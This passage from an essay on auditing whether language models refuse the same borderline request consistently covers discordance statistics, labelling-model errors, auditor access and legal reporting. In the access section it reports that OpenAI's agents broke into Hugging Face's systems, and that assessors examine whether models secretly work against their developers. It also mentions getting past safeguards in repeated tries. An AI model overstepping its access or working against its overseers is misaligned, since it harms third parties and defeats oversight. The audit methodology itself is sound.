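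The next step is to label each answer as a refusal, partial help or full help. For the novel, a program can compare the answer with the book and count the matching words. Answers to most other requests need a reader, usually another language model. Jordan used two models, neither from the company whose model was being tested, and counted an answer as help only if both labelled it that way. As a check, Jordan also labelled 100 answers without seeing the models' labels. Where the two models had agreed, Jordan's label matched theirs 91 per cent of the time.

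### Estimating discordance

Suppose the model refuses a request k times in n runs. Any two runs can stand for two users, so there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of users, and in k(n − k) of them one user is refused and the other is helped. The estimated discordance is the share of pairs that differ:

$$\hat{D} = \frac{2k(n-k)}{n(n-1)}$$

With 4 refusals in 20 runs, 64 of the 190 pairs differ, so the estimated chance that two runs differ is 0.34. Putting the observed refusal rate of 0.2 into 2p(1 − p) gives 0.32, which is too low because the formula in effect also compares each run with itself. The result is 5% too low with 20 runs and 20% too low with five.

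The same count works with three labels. If $n_c$ answers have label $c$, then

$$\hat{D} = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Larsen gives the labels for three unstable requests, each with 20 answers. The first had 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full ones. That makes 1 + 55 + 21 = 77 matching pairs out of 190, so 113 differ and the discordance is 0.59. The table also shows the discordance when partial answers count as help, and the average gap in value between two users' answers, with a full answer again worth 1, a partial one 0.6 and a refusal 0.

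| Request | Refused / partial / full | Discordance, three labels | Discordance, refusal or any help | Average gap in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyrighted content | 2 / 11 / 7 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Harmful instructions | 3 / 9 / 8 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Copyrighted passage | 10 / 7 / 3 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.42 |

With three labels, the requests look almost equally inconsistent, but only the third request often results in one user getting help and another getting none. By that measure, it is nearly three times as inconsistent as the first. An auditor should therefore publish the counts so that readers can apply whichever measure they care about.

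These figures don't describe any real service, because Larsen's 20 answers came from five runs at each of four temperatures. A model that always refused at the two higher temperatures and always helped at the two lower ones would show a discordance of 0.53 over the 20 runs, even though it would treat any two users at the same temperature alike. An audit of a service should use only the temperature the service itself uses.

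### Why flip rates mislead

A flip rate is easier to explain than discordance, but it rises with the number of runs. A request that the model refuses 5 per cent of the time will flip in about 23 per cent of five-run tests, 64 per cent of twenty-run tests and over 99 per cent of hundred-run tests, although its discordance is 0.095 however many runs are used.

Flip rates can also make two models with similar average discordance look very different. Suppose one model has a 5 per cent chance of refusing each request on each run, while another decides a fifth of its requests by a coin toss and the rest consistently. Their average discordances are 0.095 and 0.10. Their flip rates would be 23 and 19 per cent in a five-run test, but 64 and 20 per cent in a twenty-run test.

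Larsen's stability index has a milder version of the same fault. The fewer runs an auditor makes, the more stable the model seems. If a model is split 50:50 between two labels, the most common label takes half the answers in the long run, but in a test of five runs it takes 69 per cent on average, since five runs can't divide evenly.

Average refusal rates are not enough to audit consistency, because they can stay the same while individual users get different answers. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) collected answers from 13 models twice. On the 138 requests used in both rounds, the refusal patterns had a correlation of .975 and differed by about 3 percentage points on average.

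### How many runs are enough

Larsen recommends one run per request under greedy decoding, three at a low temperature, five at higher temperatures, ten when pooling temperatures, and ten or more before a company decides to release a model. These numbers are meant for finding the most common label. Three pooled runs of Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority label from all 20 runs for 95.1 per cent of requests, and ten runs matched it for 97.8 per cent. These figures slightly overstate the agreement because the smaller samples came from the same 20 runs.

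Estimating discordance takes more runs. With three runs and two labels, the estimate for a single request can only be 0 or 0.67. Even twenty runs leave a lot of uncertainty. If a model refuses a request one time in ten, the true discordance is 0.18, but the estimate from twenty runs could easily fall anywhere from 0 to 0.34.

In an average over many requests, these errors largely cancel out. Jordan found that precision depended more on the number of requests than on the number of repeats, because requests differ so much. Jordan measured a persuasion effect, but the same should hold for discordance. An auditor who can do 2,000 runs will therefore usually get a better average by running 400 requests five times each than by running 20 requests a hundred times each.

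An average can hide a few very inconsistent requests, so a sensible compromise is to run every request five or ten times, then run those that look inconsistent a few hundred more times. The final estimate for those requests should use only the new runs, because some will have looked inconsistent in the first runs by chance.

Clear cases need the most runs. An auditor needs about 300 runs without a refusal to be 95 per cent confident that a model refuses Miriam's sentence no more than one time in a hundred. The auditor needs about 6,000 refusals in a row to show, with the same confidence, that a model answers a question about a dangerous virus no more than once in 2,000 runs.

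### Mistakes by the labelling model

Labelling errors usually make a model look less consistent than it is. Suppose a model refuses a request every time, but the labelling model mistakes 5 per cent of the refusals for help. The measured discordance will be 0.095, when the truth is zero. If the labelling model gets either kind of answer wrong with probability e, and its mistakes are independent, then

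$$D_{\text{measured}} = \frac{1-(1-2e)^2(1-2D)}{2}$$

If the labelling model mislabels 5% of answers (e = 0.05), a true discordance of 0.18 is measured as 0.24, while 0.5 is still measured as 0.5. Labelling errors inflate measured discordance most when the model being audited is most consistent. A perfectly consistent model would exceed a ceiling of 0.02 for clear cases if the labelling model mislabelled more than about 1% of answers.

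Larsen's labels may not have been that good. Two labelling models, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, both labelled 35,005 answers and agreed on 89.1 per cent of them. That sounds high, but most of the answers were refusals, so two models giving out labels at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 71 per cent of the time. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how far the agreement goes from chance towards perfection:

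$$\kappa = \frac{0.891 - 0.712}{1 - 0.712} = 0.62$$

The two models agreed much less often on the answers that matter for borderline cases. They gave the same label to only 46 per cent of the 7,072 answers that at least one of them labelled as something other than a refusal. No person labelled the answers, so we don't know which model was right when they disagreed, or how often both were wrong.

Larsen also checked whether Claude 3.5 Haiku gave identical texts the same label. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 7B produced exactly the same text five times for 154 requests, but the labels were mixed for nine of them. Labelling therefore caused at least nine of Qwen's 81 flips at that temperature. For Llama 3.1 8B, the labels were mixed for one of 643 such requests. Claude 3.5 Haiku ran at its default temperature, which probably contributed to the mixed labels. An auditor can remove this inconsistency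 by labelling each distinct text once and reusing the label.

Other errors are harder to remove. When Larsen kept only the answers on which both labelling models agreed, the flip rate fell from 26.8 to 17.5 per cent. Larsen points out that this drop can't all be attributed to labelling error, because labellers often disagree about the half-helpful answers that an inconsistent model produces. Discarding those answers removes real inconsistency too.

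*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a better approach, measuring the labelling model's error rates and correcting for them. In its example, the labelling model misses 10 per cent of the cases it should count and wrongly counts 30 per cent of the others. With those error rates, a true refusal rate of 5 per cent would be measured as 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.3, or 33 per cent. An auditor who knew the error rates could recover the true rate by calculating (0.33 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 0.05. People must label a sample of answers to find the error rates, and the correction assumes that these rates are the same for every request.

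The question put to a labelling model also affects how reliable its labels are. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), two labelling models from different companies agreed well about which harmless requests a model had refused (kappa 0.847), but much less about harmful compliance in borderline answers (correlation 0.356). A consistency audit only has to establish whether Daniel got his passage, so the labelling model doesn't have to judge whether giving it to him was harmful.

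A labelling model may also refuse to label some answers. *JudgeSense* (2026) reports that one model declined to judge a quarter of the items in a relevance test, while another declined none. Leaving out the unlabelled answers could distort the result, since they are probably the most sensitive. The auditor can instead report a range. If 20 answers include 3 refusals, 12 helpful answers and 5 without a label, the discordance lies between 0.27 and 0.51, depending on how those 5 would have been labelled.

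### Testing for systematic differences

To find out whether a surname or a synonym affects decisions, the auditor changes that one feature, leaves everything else alone, and runs both versions many times. Suppose the model refuses one version with probability p and the other with probability q. The discordance between a user of each is

$$p(1-q)+q(1-p) = \frac{2p(1-p)+2q(1-q)}{2} + (p-q)^2$$

The first term on the right is the average discordance within each version, which is noise. The second comes from the systematic difference between versions. In the earlier example of local and foreign surnames, with refusal rates of 10 and 30 per cent, the total discordance is 0.34, of which 0.30 is noise and only 0.04 comes from the surname. The auditor should therefore compare the two refusal rates directly.

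The number of runs needed depends on the size of the difference. By the usual formula, about 60 runs of each version give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 10 and 30 per cent. For rates of 19 and 21 per cent, it takes about 6,300 of each. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues collected one answer for each question and identity. That is enough to compare averages over all their questions, but not to tell whether the model treats two users differently on any one of them.

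An auditor who tests many features will also find some differences by chance. At the conventional 5% significance threshold, testing forty changes that have no real effect would produce about two apparent effects. It helps to include a few dummy comparisons between identical versions and to retest any surprising result with new runs and new requests.

Auditors don't seem to need access to a model's internals to check its consistency. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small classifiers and had a second program estimate how differently each one treated two groups. When that program was reasonably large, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut its average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the classifier's internal layers cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap between groups is a difference between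 two averages of outputs, which the auditor can already see. Small classifiers are very different from a chat service, but the same reasoning applies to refusal rates.

### What a good result leaves open

An audit can find that Ruth and Daniel would almost always get the same answer without showing that the answer is right. A model that reliably quotes 600 words and one that reliably stops at 20 could both score a discordance of zero, and the counts would not show which is better for readers or novelists. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) notes that earlier studies found only a weak correlation between correctness and consistency.

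A company could also achieve low discordance by refusing everyone. Publishing refusal rates alongside discordance would expose this, but the audit would still show only that the company became stricter. Deciding whether it had a good reason requires evaluating the rule.

The company might also treat the auditor differently from other users. Goyal and colleagues tested a related kind of cheating, in which a developer answers a query with the model's response to some other input. A program that saw only the final yes-or-no decisions detected the switch no better than chance. It did better when it could see the scores behind the decisions, and better still with the internal layers. A consistency auditor sees only final answers, so the best protection may be to run some of the tests from ordinary accounts that the company doesn't know are the auditor's, and compare their refusal rates with those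 from the other tests.

### What access auditors have in 2026

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes the minimum access for an audit as the ability to sample a system through an API with generous request limits. Anyone willing to pay can get something close to this. Jordan collected tens of thousands of answers from commercial models through public APIs, and many consistency audits would need no more access than that.

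A company could still help a good deal by keeping one version running for the length of the audit, saying whether the model or a separate filter refused each request, and providing a sample of real requests with personal details removed. None of this seems as sensitive as the source code that companies have begun to show some outsiders.

That deeper access has come with many conditions. In June, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, including a version it calls "railfree". It did so under a confidentiality agreement that also required OpenAI to approve the published post. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers were limited to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved.

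In November, OpenAI announced that four organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, would work as assessors inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they may see material including model checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on the assessment. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo and must approve what Transluce sees. OpenAI responded that no standards exist yet for this work and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

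For Ruth and Daniel, the subject of these assessments matters more than their depth. ITPro says they examine whether models might secretly work against their developers, and whether the company's monitoring and alignment tests would catch it. These dangers are much more serious than inconsistent refusals, so the priority is understandable. But an assessor could do this well without checking whether a model responds consistently to the same borderline request.

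Auditors may also have to negotiate with AI companies for control over their reports. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions, though it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it only redacts confidential information. An auditor who uses an ordinary account avoids most of this negotiation but knows less about the system.

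### What companies and laws ask auditors to report

Current guidance covers much of what a consistency audit would need to record, but for other purposes. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to state the model, its reasoning setting, its tools and safeguards, and the number of attempts. It lists three kinds of claims that evaluators usually test: what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold up, and how it compares with other models. None of the three is about whether two people who make the same request get the same answer. The playbook discusses refusals mainly because they can hide a model's abilities.

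Readers can still calculate a consistency figure from any report that gives counts. If testers try one prompt 50 times and get past the safeguards five times, the discordance (the chance that two tries picked at random had different outcomes) is 2 × 5 × 45/(50 × 49), or 0.18. But we learn little from prompts written to defeat safeguards about how consistently a system would treat a teacher who asks for a page of a novel.

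Larsen recommends reporting stability alongside the usual scores from safety tests. Buyl and colleagues want standard measures for monitoring how labellers and models use their discretion when principles conflict or give no clear answer.

Legal requirements are mostly aimed at other problems too. In September, leading AI companies signed a voluntary White House document that, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), includes a pledge to have an independent auditor or evaluator assess their safety practices. California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which Goyal and colleagues say the law defines narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, which compare how often the tools select people of different sexes and races. Such an audit could catch a model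 that refuses people with foreign surnames more often, but it would miss one that refuses people at random.

The EU's Digital Services Act may come closest to requiring a consistency audit. ChatGPT is designated as a search engine under the Act, so it must undergo independent audits, which cover the duty to apply restrictions objectively. If regulators decide that this duty extends to refusals, which is doubtful, an auditor would have a legal reason to send ChatGPT the same request a few hundred times and publish how often it refused.
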